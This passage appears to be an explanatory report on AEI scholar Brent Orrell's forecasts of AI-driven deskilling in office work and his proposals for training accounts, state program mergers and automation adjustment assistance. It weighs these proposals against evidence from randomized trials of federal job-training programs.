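# Brent Orrell's proposals for training and reskilling workers as AI changes their jobs

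## Who is Brent Orrell, and how does he expect AI to change work?

Brent Orrell, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, proposes that the US government put more of its job-training money into accounts that workers control. He would revive a lapsed program for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade and rebuild it for people who lose them to automation. He also argues, partly with co-authors, for letting states merge their training and welfare offices, for local data to predict which skills employers will want, and for incentives that keep firms training beginners.

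Orrell came to the subject from government. An Oregon native with a degree in European history, he worked for members of Congress from 1987 to 2001. *Brent R. Orrell Biography* (2008), apparently an official text that a blog reposted, lists his main posts. He was deputy legislative director to Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, from 1989 to 1996, then legislative director to Senator Dan Coats, a Republican, until 1998. He was next administrative assistant to Representative Gil Gutknecht until 2000, and then legislative director to Senator Sam Brownback.

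Orrell joined the George W. Bush administration in 2001. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Biography of Deputy Assistant Secretary* (2008), he was the first director of the department's Center for Faith-Based and Community Initiatives, until 2005, and the author of Ready4Work, a three-year trial program that helped people leaving prison find jobs. He then became deputy assistant secretary for policy and external relations at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and served during 2007 as deputy director of the White House faith-based office. In March 2008 the Labor Department made him principal deputy and acting head of its Employment and Training Administration, according to *Brent Orrell to Serve as ETA Acting Assistant Secretary* (2008), from the immigration lawyers' association AILA. The White House (2008) nominated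 him that June to run the agency as assistant secretary. The department still listed him as deputy assistant secretary in January 2009, and later biographies mention only the nomination.

By 2018, Orrell was at AEI and publishing on skills. According to his speaker biography, *Brent Orrell*, since 2021 he has led the Workforce Futures Initiative, in which scholars from AEI, the Brookings Institution and the Harvard Kennedy School review the evidence on job training.

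### From the factory to the office

Orrell set out his forecast most fully in *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025). He declines to give numbers because published estimates contradict one another and he thinks the technology changes too fast for any of them to stay accurate. Instead, he applies a historical pattern to today's jobs.

The pattern comes from manufacturing, where in the 1980s and 1990s robots and computers took over routine tasks that had once required a trained person. Orrell calls this de-skilling, meaning that the skill behind a task loses its market value once a machine takes the task over. Some highly skilled factory workers moved up to supervising and maintaining the robots. Less skilled workers left for other industries, sometimes at lower pay. The economy grew richer, and Orrell argues that much of the so-called hollowing out of the middle class was people moving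 up the income scale. But millions fell behind with little help, and he thinks policy must not repeat the mistake of failing to plan for them.

Economists call the wider process skill-biased technological change. On this theory, new technology raises demand for skilled workers and lowers it for less skilled ones. Computers reduced the number of factory jobs and made office workers more valuable. Wages for office skills rose, and more people went to college to acquire them.

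Orrell thinks AI is now bringing the same process to office work. He concedes in a note that the theory does not fully apply, because earlier inventions raised the value of technical skill, while AI could replace much technical work and raise the value of manual trades and of skill in dealing with people. In programming, his early example, AI builds the web pages and customer interfaces that human coders used to build, while experienced engineers are still in demand to design and maintain complex systems. He expects demand for even that work to fall as models improve.

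He then applies the pattern to four sectors that together produce about 53 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) and employ about 76 million people.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Jobs (millions) | Work Orrell expects to shrink | Work he expects to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 21.2% | 9.2 | Lower-level data analysis, manual credit checks, compliance monitoring | AI-based financial analysis, supervision of AI for compliance and bias |
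| Professional and business services | 13.2% | 22.8 | Support roles in law and consulting | AI consulting, AI-assisted recruiting and marketing |
| Government | 11.3% | 22.8 | Clerical roles | Cybersecurity, explaining AI policy to the public |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | 21.5 | Scheduling, records, billing | AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment, oversight of automated systems |

Insurance claims processing is one of the jobs Orrell names. He does not split it up task by task, but his categories make that easy to do. AI would take over the repetitive work of copying data from forms, checking claims against policies and calculating routine payments. People would still judge disputed or suspicious claims, talk with distressed policyholders and check the system's decisions for error and bias. In *Deskilling the Knowledge Economy*, a later article for the National Association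 of State Boards of Education (NASBE), Orrell lists claims processing among the work that AI can automate and says employers will instead want judgment, ethical reasoning and collaboration. An office needs fewer people for the remaining tasks than it needed for the whole job. A processor can therefore upgrade her skills, take her experience to a related job elsewhere or, in what Orrell calls the worst case, accept less skilled work at lower pay.

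Orrell draws the overall result as two curves. The first is an ordinary bell curve, with most workers in middle-skill jobs. In the second, which shows the workforce after AI, the middle is flatter but still the largest group, and both ends have grown a little because some people have moved up to harder work and others down to simpler work. Orrell calls the drawing a "visual illustration." He cites research by McKinsey and the World Economic Forum to support it, but he gives no calculation that leads from their figures to the second curve, so it can't be used to estimate how many middle-skill jobs would be lost, or by when.

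Whether AI will squeeze or widen the middle of the labor market is open to dispute. The economist David Autor, whose work Orrell cites for the shape of the first curve, has argued that AI can spread expertise as well as replace it. Orrell's AEI colleague James Pethokoukis takes up this argument in the Faster, Please! article *The End of Work?* (2026), where he says that AI could help nurses handle more diagnosis and paralegals draft complex filings, which would widen the middle.

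### Why he ranks adaptability first

Orrell argues that whether workers move up or down depends on their noncognitive skills as well as their technical ones. Noncognitive skills, which many employers call soft skills, are personal and social abilities such as communication, teamwork and reliability. *Building a Resilient Modern Workforce*, a chapter by Orrell and Mason Bishop, explains them with a competency model from the energy industry, a chart that arranges the skills of a trade in tiers. Tier 1, "personal effectiveness," covers general abilities that almost any job requires, while Tier 6 covers the skills of one particular occupation. Orrell and Bishop quote a saying from the field that people get hired for their Tier 6 skills and fired for weak Tier 1 skills. They complain that training programs spend most of their money and time on Tier 6 and largely ignore Tier 1, although people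 with weak Tier 1 skills learn the upper tiers less well and tend to stall in their careers.

Adaptability, which Orrell and Bishop define as the ability to learn in a fast-changing technological environment, comes first because of the forecast. If nobody can tell which skills employers will want in ten years, a course in coding or welding may teach a skill that is no longer in demand by then, so the ability to learn new skills is more reliably useful.

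The best evidence for this ranking comes from the Harvard economist David Deming. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), he found that jobs demanding both strong math and strong social skills had grown most as a share of US employment since 1980. The share of jobs with high social and low math demands also grew, while the share of math-heavy jobs with little social content shrank. His data end in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. The more recent evidence is weaker. It comes from job advertisements and surveys, which record what people say they value, and that may differ from what they pay for. In *Humans Are the Loop* (2025), a post for AEI, Orrell reports an analysis of job advertisements by the firm Lightcast, which found that only two of the ten skills employers sought most in AI-related postings were specific to AI. In *The Age of Uncertainty—and Opportunity*,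 Orrell and Veldran (2024) cite an IBM survey of more than 25,000 executives and workers, in which 42 percent named time management and the ability to prioritize as a crucial skill and 28 percent named proficiency in science and technology.

Orrell and Veldran also raise the problem that AI is improving at communication and at something that looks like empathy. They answer that employers still rank these skills highly and that people need them to learn anything else. The second answer is stronger, though it holds only as long as some human skill remains worth learning.

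### How his view has shifted

Orrell's view of who gains from AI has changed considerably in two years. In the 2024 report, he and David Veldran, then a research assistant at AEI, reviewed more than a decade of forecasts and found no consensus. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, while Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure for developed countries at about 9 percent in 2016. Studies of what had happened so far mostly found little effect on total employment. The encouraging results were for less skilled workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a chat tool sharply raised the performance of weaker customer service agents, and another team found something similar for writing tasks. Orrell and Veldran mainly concluded that AI's effects on work were uncertain, and they advised people to spread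 their learning across several kinds of skill, as an investor spreads money across stocks.

By February 2025 Orrell was optimistic. In the op-ed *AI and the Future of Work Looks Bright* (2025), he wrote that the available data pointed to gains for both high-skill and middle-skill workers. He cited David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, who argued that disruptions of this kind take decades and warned that the present is a "critical window" for policy. Four months later, *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* identified mid-level office workers as most at risk. The two texts do not necessarily conflict, because one technology can both increase how much people produce, which was the op-ed's main subject, and replace tasks that employers now pay people to do, which was the report's.

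Orrell next changed his mind about which age group gains most from AI. In January 2026, he told host Kevin Frazier on *Is this your last "job"?* (2026), an episode of the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, that the people gaining most were those with 15 or 20 years of work experience. They have what he calls domain expertise, knowledge of a line of work that comes mostly from doing it, and they can use AI on problems they already understand. He said that as recently as the previous fall he had expected young people to do better because they would adapt more easily.

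Orrell had already seen evidence against that expectation. In AEI's *Learning by Doing* (September 2025), he discussed a newer study by Brynjolfsson, which found that since 2022, employment growth for early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI had lagged 13 percent behind that of their peers in less exposed fields, while employment for experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 findings that AI helped the weakest workers most, because the early studies measured how well people performed in jobs they already had, and the later one measured employment. Even when AI makes novices better at their jobs, it does them little good if firms automate the tasks on which novices used to learn.

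### Years, decades or less

Through these revisions, Orrell has mostly continued to believe that the change will be gradual. On Scaling Laws, he compared it to a slowly rising sea rather than a tsunami, and said that a transformed economy was years, perhaps decades, away.

Orrell compares AI to electricity, which he says took 20 years to reshape the economy. Owners had built factories upward around a central power source, near water or a coal mine. Electricity let them spread the work out on one level and move it closer to workers and materials, but they had to rebuild their plants to benefit. He argues that firms face a similar task with AI. Capital is limited, staff need new skills, most early trials fail, and a company gains little if it adds AI without changing how it works.

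Adoption figures fit that picture. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share exceeds 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, still advised patience at the end of November. In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (2026), he describes a survey from spring 2026 that covered ordinary members of the public as well as economists, AI specialists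 and practiced forecasters. In every group, roughly four in five people expected the end of 2030 to be broadly similar to 2026.

The technology itself is advancing at a different pace. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Forecasts have changed accordingly. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless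 developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These numbers do not directly refute Orrell. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, many with answers that a computer can check, and work in an insurance office is messier. AI's capabilities and its adoption can also grow at different speeds for some time. Pethokoukis describes this with a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: "two exponentials," with fast growth in what AI can do and slower growth in its spread through the economy. Security reviews, budgets, legal liability and the need for clients' trust all slow adoption.

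The dispute is over whether improvements in AI will speed up its adoption. Electricity is a poor guide here, because an AI system that can do a day or more of skilled software work can help rewrite the systems that slow its own adoption, while an electric motor could not help its owner redesign the factory. In Senate testimony, Will Rinehart, another AEI scholar, distinguished three kinds of technology (Rinehart, 2026): those that raise productivity until everyone has them, those that force whole sectors to reorganize, and those that improve the process of discovery itself. Orrell's analogy covers the first two. If AI also belongs to the third, 20 years is probably too long an estimate. Orrell comes close to granting this in his NASBE article, where he writes that AI's cycle of improvement may accelerate as systems begin to improve themselves, and that the window for preparation is narrowing.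 That is hard to reconcile with the advice on the podcast to relax.

AI can also harm particular workers well before it changes the economy as a whole. The gap that Brynjolfsson found for early-career workers opened within three years, when most businesses did not use AI. If that finding holds, two decades could be about right for rebuilding the economy, but a claims processor's job could be at risk much sooner, as soon as her own employer finishes automating.

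### What a faster change would do to retraining

Orrell and Bishop note that retraining takes effort, fees and lost income while the worker is out of work, and that learning gets harder with age. Workers earn this back over years in the new job, so retraining is worthwhile only if the new skill stays in demand. If METR's trend continued, the time horizon of AI models would grow about tenfold during a one-year course, and someone who had trained for routine screen work could graduate into a job that was already disappearing. Choosing a course would be harder too. Orrell said on Scaling Laws that businesses can see a few months ahead at best and cannot yet tell anyone which skills they will need. A sudden wave of layoffs would also send many people to federal programs that have a weak record with laid-off workers.

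Adaptability would hold its value better than any single skill, but it takes the longest to develop. Orrell traces noncognitive skills largely to early childhood, and in *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* he recommends building them through nurse visits to new mothers, mentoring and preschool programs. Children who benefit from these today will start work in the 2040s. For adults, he has some hope for coaching by AI chatbots, but claims only "tantalizing early evidence" for it.

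If the change is fast, the agenda would therefore need to focus less on courses and more on income support and measures that give workers time to adjust. Other institutions have begun to plan on that basis. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) includes "brakes," guardrails meant to slow the disruption, in a four-part framework that covers much more than retraining. A second Brookings paper, *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, expects uneven effects and favors targeted measures over broad ones, which is closer to Orrell's own preference. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of change does not justify delay.

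*Learning by Doing* proposes to "stress-test" workforce policy now, in case Orrell is wrong about how fast AI will change work. Government and industry would work through scenarios of serious job loss and keep a playbook of responses, matched to how many workers lose their jobs and what kind of work they did.

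## What does the evidence say about existing training programs?

Outside colleges, most federally funded job training in the United States runs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Congress passed it in 2014 to replace a similar law, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998. The Labor Department divides the money among the states by formula, and the states pass most of it to local boards on which employers hold many of the seats. The boards oversee between 2,500 and 3,000 job centers. Anyone can use a center to search for work. People who need more can get one-on-one help from staff, and those who qualify for training can get an Individual Training Account (ITA), a voucher for a course on a state-approved list.

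Two programs serve adults. The Adult program is open to anyone aged 18 or over, with priority for people on low incomes when money is short. The Dislocated Worker program is broadly for people who have lost a job and are unlikely to return to the same occupation or industry. A laid-off insurance claims processor would normally use this program. Both programs pay for training only when no other source, such as a federal Pell Grant for low-income students, will cover it.

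In fiscal 2022, WIOA's main job programs received $5.3 billion, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Reforming Federal Workforce Development Funding to Empower States*. Of that, $3.2 billion went to the states for adults, youth and dislocated workers, and $1.7 billion went to Job Corps, a residential program for disadvantaged young people. Little of the money pays for training. In *Workforce Development in the US* (2025), the Georgetown economist Harry Holzer cites an estimate that the adult and dislocated worker programs spend about $500 million a year to train about 200,000 people. He puts the average individual training account (ITA) at about $2,500.

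Orrell thinks this system is largely unprepared for AI. At a conference in June 2025, he called it "underfunded," "very slow to adapt" and "poorly aligned to labor markets," according to the Cleveland Fed's *Millions Ready to Work But Face Barriers, New and Old* (2025). Funding has shrunk. Holzer puts total WIOA spending, including vocational rehabilitation for people with disabilities, at about $11 billion, compared with about $65 billion in today's dollars around 1980, though the earlier figure also included spending on public jobs. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, blames red tape more. It says job centers must collect more than 30 pages of data on each participant, and it would turn the money into block grants for the states.

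### The national trial

The Workforce Futures Initiative, which Orrell leads, spent three years reviewing evaluations of these programs. Orrell and Bishop write that WIOA services brought modest gains for low-income adults and no significant gains for dislocated workers or youth. They add that nobody knows whether these limited results are due to poor design, poor administration or too little money.

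The most rigorous evidence comes from a national trial of the adult and dislocated worker programs under WIA, which offered much the same services as WIOA does. The research firm Mathematica ran the trial for the Labor Department and published the main results in 2017 as *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. The trial enrolled more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen local areas between November 2011 and April 2013. Researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first could use all WIA services, including training, the second could get staff help but no WIA money for training for 15 months, and the third could use only the basic services open to everyone.

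Access to staff help raised earnings. In surveys covering 30 months, people who could get this help earned about $7,100, or 20 percent, more than those limited to basic services. Government earnings records covering 36 months show a smaller gain of about $3,300, or 7 percent. Both gains are large given that the group with access to staff help received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance. The gains exceeded the costs on both measures.

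By contrast, Mathematica detected no added benefit from access to WIA-funded training. But the trial was a weak test of training, because many people without access to WIA money paid for courses themselves or found other funding. Half of the group with full access enrolled in a course, compared with 41 percent of the group that could get only staff help. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, that nine-point difference in enrollment would raise the full-access group's average pay by only about $90, which is easy to miss. Mathematica therefore calls its evidence on training inconclusive, though it leans toward no benefit within 30 months.

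The trial supports Orrell's complaint about poor alignment. Among people with full access who trained for a specific occupation, only 41 percent found a job in it. The trial's timing may also have hurt the results. Unemployment averaged about 8 percent in 2012, funding for the two programs was at its lowest in more than a decade, and many local areas ran out of training money.

The contrast between low-income adults and dislocated workers is clearer in studies without random assignment. Holzer reviews two that compared trainees with similar job seekers who did not train. Training raised the earnings of low-income adults by 11 to 16 percent, but it did less, or nothing, for dislocated workers, who are often older and whose new jobs may pay less than the ones they lost. Even careful comparisons like these can't fully rule out that the people who chose training differed from those who didn't.

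### Sector-based training

The clear exception to this record is sector-based training, which Orrell calls one of the "rare gems" in the Futuro Health podcast interview *Brent Orrell, Senior Fellow at The American Enterprise Institute*. An organization brings together employers in an industry that has trouble filling well-paid jobs, and the employers help shape the course. Trainees learn both technical and noncognitive skills, and they get practical support, such as help with transportation or living costs, so that more of them finish. Orrell and Bishop add that good programs aim for jobs that stretch the trainee's abilities. Holzer notes that the programs also screen out many applicants with weak skills or other serious barriers to work.

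Per Scholas, a nonprofit that began in New York, trains people for jobs in information technology (IT). Straight Talk on Evidence, which reviews policy trials, reports that two well-conducted randomized trials of its program found large earnings gains. The second trial, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people at four providers, 690 of them at Per Scholas. MDRC's *Industry-Focused Training Has the Power to Reduce Inequities in Employment* reports that Per Scholas had the largest earnings effects of the four. Holzer puts the earnings gains from the best sector programs, including WorkAdvance, at about 30 percent, lasting five to nine years.

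Year Up trains young adults for IT and financial services and places them in internships. Its trial enrolled 2,544 people aged 18 to 24. In the third year, the Year Up group earned $7,011, or 40 percent, more than the control group, according to J-PAL (2022), a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Large gains lasted to the end of the five-year study. Project QUEST in San Antonio, which helps low-income adults through college courses, still raised earnings by 15 percent in the eleventh year (Arnold Ventures, *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*).

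Few programs do as well. Holzer notes that of the ten programs in a set of federal trials of career training, only Year Up produced lasting earnings gains. An attempt in the 1990s to copy the Center for Employment Training, a successful California program, gave disappointing results. Cost is another obstacle, since the best-known models can cost up to $10,000 per student, four times the average ITA. According to *What's Working in America's Workforce System* (2024), by Orrell's colleagues at AEI, small size may be crucial to these programs' success because it fosters close ties with participants. Yet the Workforce Futures Initiative wants to expand them from a few thousand people to tens of thousands.

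Some groups may also gain less than others. In a 2023 working paper, economists Namrata Narain and Kadeem Noray found that Black participants and women benefited significantly less from sector programs. Orrell and Bishop, who report the finding in a note, suggest that programs may steer people toward industries where others like them already work. Physically able men, for example, may be steered into construction, where raises are often bigger. Not every trial shows this pattern. MDRC reports that the earnings gap between Black and white participants narrowed substantially in WorkAdvance, and Abt Global found that Year Up was equally likely to help young women and young men onto higher-wage paths. But only six of the 27 career training evaluations that the Joint Center examined reported results by race.

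### How much freedom should a voucher give?

Orrell and Bishop want most workers to choose their own training, with a counselor available as a sounding board. They say a Mathematica study demonstrated the "superior performance" of the kind of Individual Training Account (ITA) that gives workers the most choice. The results of that experiment, reported in *Improving the Effectiveness of Individual Training Accounts* (Perez-Johnson, Moore and Santillano, 2011), do not support the claim as they state it.

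The experiment randomly assigned 7,920 people in eight local areas to three versions of the voucher and followed them for six to eight years. Under Structured Choice, counselors were supposed to steer people toward courses with a high return, and could reject poor choices and tailor the size of the award. Guided Choice, the closest to usual practice, combined a fixed award with some required counseling. Maximum Choice offered the same fixed award but made further counseling voluntary, and only 4 percent of that group asked for any.

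| | Structured Choice | Guided Choice | Maximum Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cap on the award | $7,625 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Average award | $4,625 | $2,861 | $2,888 |
| Entered training | 73% | 71% | More than 75% |
| Completed a program | 62% | 58% | 64% |
| Earned a certificate or degree | 57% | 53% | 59% |
| Quarterly earnings in the last two years | About $7,200 | Over $500 less than Structured Choice | Not significantly different from either |
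| Net benefit to society per person, compared with Guided Choice | $46,600 | n/a | $16,900, not statistically different from zero |

Maximum Choice got the most people into training, which is the main reason its completion rate was slightly higher than the others. But only Structured Choice, the most restrictive version on paper, significantly raised earnings over usual practice. Mathematica concluded in its summary that voluntary counseling would "neither save money nor benefit job seekers." Orrell and Bishop's reading therefore holds for participation in training but not for later earnings.

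Strict supervision probably does not explain the result either. Counselors mostly declined to tell people which course to take. They thought people would commit more to a course they had chosen, and they considered the available labor market information unreliable and quickly outdated, a complaint close to Orrell's own. The main difference in practice was the size of the awards, and Perez-Johnson and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the larger ones, which let people afford better-matched courses. They can't say whether the same awards would have worked without counseling.

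This evidence gives Orrell and Bishop a reasonable case for their proposal to make accounts larger, but a weaker one for their proposal to reduce counseling. People left to choose on their own did not pick worse occupations, so the extra freedom seems to have done no harm. But all participants had already received counseling, about five hours on average, before qualifying for training, so the experiment did not test a system without advice. The later national trial is another reason to be cautious about cutting counseling, because staff help was the service that clearly helped.

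The $46,600 figure also depends on the researchers' assumption that the earnings gain would last until retirement, about 20 years for the typical participant. If AI makes skills obsolete faster, as Orrell expects, the benefit would be smaller. However, a larger award cost only about $1,200 more per person and could pay for itself within a few years.

### From low-wage workers to laid-off office staff

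The strongest results come from sector programs, which mainly move young or low-wage workers into better jobs. These are not the workers Orrell worries about most. According to J-PAL, 45 percent of Year Up's participants earned at least $15 an hour at 18 months, compared with 15 percent without the program. That wage is a large step up for a 20-year-old in a low-paid job, but a claims processor who used to earn $25 an hour could take a $15 job and still be much worse off than before.

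The evidence is limited by the jobs involved as well as the people. Per Scholas and Year Up trainees in the published trials were preparing for work in IT and financial services before ChatGPT appeared. Orrell now expects AI to take over much of the routine work in finance and programming, and the early employment data he cites show young workers in jobs exposed to AI falling behind. A program that worked because it led to an entry-level IT job may not work if employers stop offering that job. Close ties with employers might help a program notice the change and adapt, but the published trials can't show whether it would adapt fast enough.

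The participants in the ITA experiment were more like the workers Orrell is concerned with. About 70 percent were dislocated workers, and roughly a quarter had at least a bachelor's degree. On average, they were 41 years old and had held their last job for more than four years. The results suggest that better-funded training can help such people earn more than cheaper training does. The experiment can't show how much either kind helps compared with no training, because everyone in it could get a voucher. The overall record for dislocated workers is weak, but Holzer also cites two studies of unemployed workers who enrolled at community colleges, one of them on displaced workers, that found earnings gains of 7 to 10 percent.

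Critics are harsher. The Heritage Foundation read the national trial's early results as further evidence that federal programs have been ineffective for decades. In June 2026, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?* that the country had already tried retraining after factories closed and that the payoff was "weak at best." She quotes Molly Kinder of Brookings, who calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention." Thorbecke's deeper, political objection is that leaders can promise retraining in place of real help and then blame workers who fail to adapt.

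Part of her criticism applies to Orrell. She complains that the usual advice, to combine AI fluency with human qualities such as emotional intelligence and critical thinking, lists desirable traits but gives a laid-off worker no plan. Orrell gave nearly the same list at the Cleveland Fed conference, and it does not tell a claims processor, for example, which course to take. He also told the audience there that "no one is going to rescue you on this," but went on to say that employers and others must give workers the information and money to retrain.

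Orrell and Bishop respond to the poor record by arguing that missing evidence is "not the same as saying nothing works," since nobody can observe a world without WIOA and evaluators rarely follow people long enough to see later gains. This is only partly convincing. A randomized trial is designed to provide the missing comparison, even if people in the control group could find training elsewhere. Mathematica also doubts that large gains would appear later, because the typical trainee had finished training about eight months into the study and earlier research usually found benefits within three years.

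His argument about funding is better. AEI describes a "policy catch-22" in which Congress will not spend more without evidence of success, and programs may not succeed without more money. The ITA experiment fits that account, since awards about $1,800 larger were associated with higher earnings years later. It supports testing better-funded training for displaced office workers, but it does not show that such training works. Holzer reported in August 2025 that a randomized evaluation of WIOA itself was under way but had no results yet.

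## How would he change federal help for displaced workers?

Orrell wants displaced workers to have more money for retraining and more say in how they spend it. In *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy*, he proposes larger Individual Training Accounts (ITAs) and a new program, Automation Adjustment Assistance, for people who lose their jobs to automation. In their chapter, Orrell and Bishop also back larger ITAs but do not mention Automation Adjustment Assistance. They would also let states merge their training and welfare programs.

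### Accounts that cover more than tuition

Orrell and Bishop would offer Individual Training Accounts (ITAs) to more people, make them large enough to cover expensive sector-based training, and turn them into Career Advancement Accounts. Workers could also use the money for housing, transportation or childcare if one of these needs kept them from working, or to move to a region with better jobs. The George W. Bush administration used the same name for training accounts it proposed in 2006.

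Larger accounts would require a larger budget to train the same number of people. The best-known sector programs can cost $10,000 per person. At that price, the money that now trains about 200,000 people a year would train 50,000. Training all 200,000 would cost $2 billion, not counting childcare or rent.

Orrell and Bishop blame the shortage of ITAs on inefficient and redundant administration, and they would raise funding and streamline the system. Spending less on paperwork would help, as long as it did not reduce the staff help that worked in the national trial. Orrell himself wants more money for case managers or AI coaching systems to guide people who need help changing jobs.

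The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, also thinks WIOA pays too little per person, and it would give trainees stipends for rent, food, transportation and childcare. But it warns that many training providers already charge high fees for credentials that do not improve a student's job prospects. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) raises the same concern about large vouchers, citing the poor record of weakly regulated for-profit schools. Such schools could earn more from each student if accounts were bigger, so states would have to screen their lists of approved courses more strictly.

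Orrell suggests that ITAs could eventually become "career learning accounts" modeled on 401(k)s, the retirement accounts that US workers and their employers pay into. Workers, employers and government could all contribute money for retraining. Because savings take years to build up, these accounts would do little for someone who loses her job soon. Low-paid workers could also save the least, so they would have less for retraining unless the government contributed more for them.

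### One door or many

A worker with a bigger account may still have to visit several offices to get help. Orrell and Bishop give the example of Oregon, which runs WIOA, adult education, vocational rehabilitation, employment services and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main cash welfare program, through multiple agencies and subagencies. Each program has its own funding, reporting rules, facilities and case managers.

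In the 1990s, Utah used federal waivers to merge its workforce, education and human services programs into one Department of Workforce Services, where a family can get help from all of them through one office and one case manager. Orrell and Bishop call this the one-door model. It depends on an agreement that lets Utah divide shared costs among its programs and report through a single federal department, Health and Human Services. Congress let Utah keep the arrangement when it passed the Workforce Investment Act in 1998, but no other state has won permission for a similar merger.

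Orrell and Bishop argue that the one-door model costs less to run and confuses people less. They give no figures for its effect on jobs or earnings, and Utah differs from Oregon in many other ways, so comparing the two states illustrates the model but doesn't show that it works better. They partly concede this, since they want more states to experiment to produce the missing evidence.

In 2024, Congress nearly let a few states waive most of the rules in the part of WIOA that funds job centers and training, much as states experimented with welfare in the 1990s. The House passed the Stronger Workforce for America Act, which would have allowed the waivers, by 378 to 26 on April 9. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, had already set up a task force to prepare his state to apply. That December, negotiators added a revised version of the act to the year-end spending bill, then removed it amid disputes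 over the size of the package and other spending.

House Republicans brought the bill back in 2026 as H.R. 8210, without the earlier bipartisan agreement. Evans (2026) compares the two versions in *WIOA Reauthorization is Back, but Partisan Changes Complicate its Path Forward*, published by the National Skills Coalition, which lobbies for job training.

| | 2024 bill | 2026 House bill |
|---|---|---|
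| States allowed to experiment | Five, according to Evans; nine, according to Orrell and Bishop | Ten |
| Which states qualify | Those with under 5 million people and labor force participation below 60% | No limits on population or participation |
| Authorized funding for dislocated workers | $1.39 billion | $1.33 billion |
| Minimum training account for a dislocated worker | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of funds reserved for training | 50% | 50% |
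| Career, technical and adult education | Stays in the Education Department | Moves to the Labor Department |

The $5,000 accounts would double the average individual training account, which is part of what Orrell wants. But the money would come from visa fees that already pay for other training projects, so Evans says the bill redirects funds without adding any.

Evans objects mainly to the state experiments, which would let states combine their WIOA money into a block grant. She argues that block grants have historically come before funding cuts. The House bill names its experiment after the Trump administration's Make America Skilled Again plan, which would fold 11 programs into one grant. Under the plan, the 2027 budget proposal would cut the programs' combined funding by $1.23 billion. Evans also fears that decisions would move away from local areas, where people know their own needs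 best.

The local boards share that fear. In *Block Grants Won't Solve America's Workforce Challenges*, the National Association of Workforce Boards questions whether governors would reach the most vulnerable people or keep serving local businesses. Governors already control 15 percent of the money, and the association thinks even that share needs clearer accountability. It also opposes the 50 percent training rule, since more than a million people found work through WIOA in one year without training. That count doesn't show how many would have found jobs anyway, but the results of the national trial lend some support to the boards' objection.

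The boards have an interest in keeping their role, and merging services need not lead to cuts. Utah still draws on separate federal funding streams and combines them itself, so other states could copy its single office without a block grant. A safer version of the experiment would guarantee each state its current funding and require an independent evaluation.

Evans wrote in April 2026 that the House bill lacked the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. But state experiments may have support beyond the Republican text. A proposed substitute dated April 16, the U.S. House of Representatives' *A Stronger Workforce for America Act* (2026), restores some of the 2024 wording and keeps a section on state demonstrations. Unless a version becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

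Some of Orrell's colleagues at the American Enterprise Institute would go much further. *Dem policymakers plan to exploit AI job fears* proposes merging 70 safety-net programs, worth more than $115 billion a year, into a block grant that states could use for retraining or relocation. It also opposes reviving any open-ended federal entitlement. That objection would apply to Automation Adjustment Assistance if Congress guaranteed benefits to everyone who qualified.

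### From trade to automation

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. According to Equitable Growth, a 2009 expansion offered up to two and a half years of income support for people in training and helped pay for health insurance, job searches and relocation. It also included wage insurance, which replaced part of the lost pay when an older worker took a lower-paid job. Congress later let the program lapse, and the Labor Department has not been able to certify new groups of workers since July 1, 2022.

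Orrell would reopen Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to people who lose their jobs to automation, which he says caused most of the manufacturing job losses between 1980 and 2010. He also wants to fix TAA's slow and bureaucratic procedures, so that workers get the full package quickly once officials certify them. An earlier Century Foundation report treated TAA as a ready-made model for job losses caused by technology, and Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021) had already proposed a "Trade and Technology Adjustment Assistance program."

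Orrell writes that evaluations found strong long-term gains for workers who obtained TAA benefits. The best support comes from Hyman (2018), *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, which followed about 300,000 workers through Census Bureau records. Labor Department investigators decided whether trade had caused a layoff, and some approved many more petitions than others. Because cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, Hyman could compare similar workers whose chances of approval differed mainly by luck.

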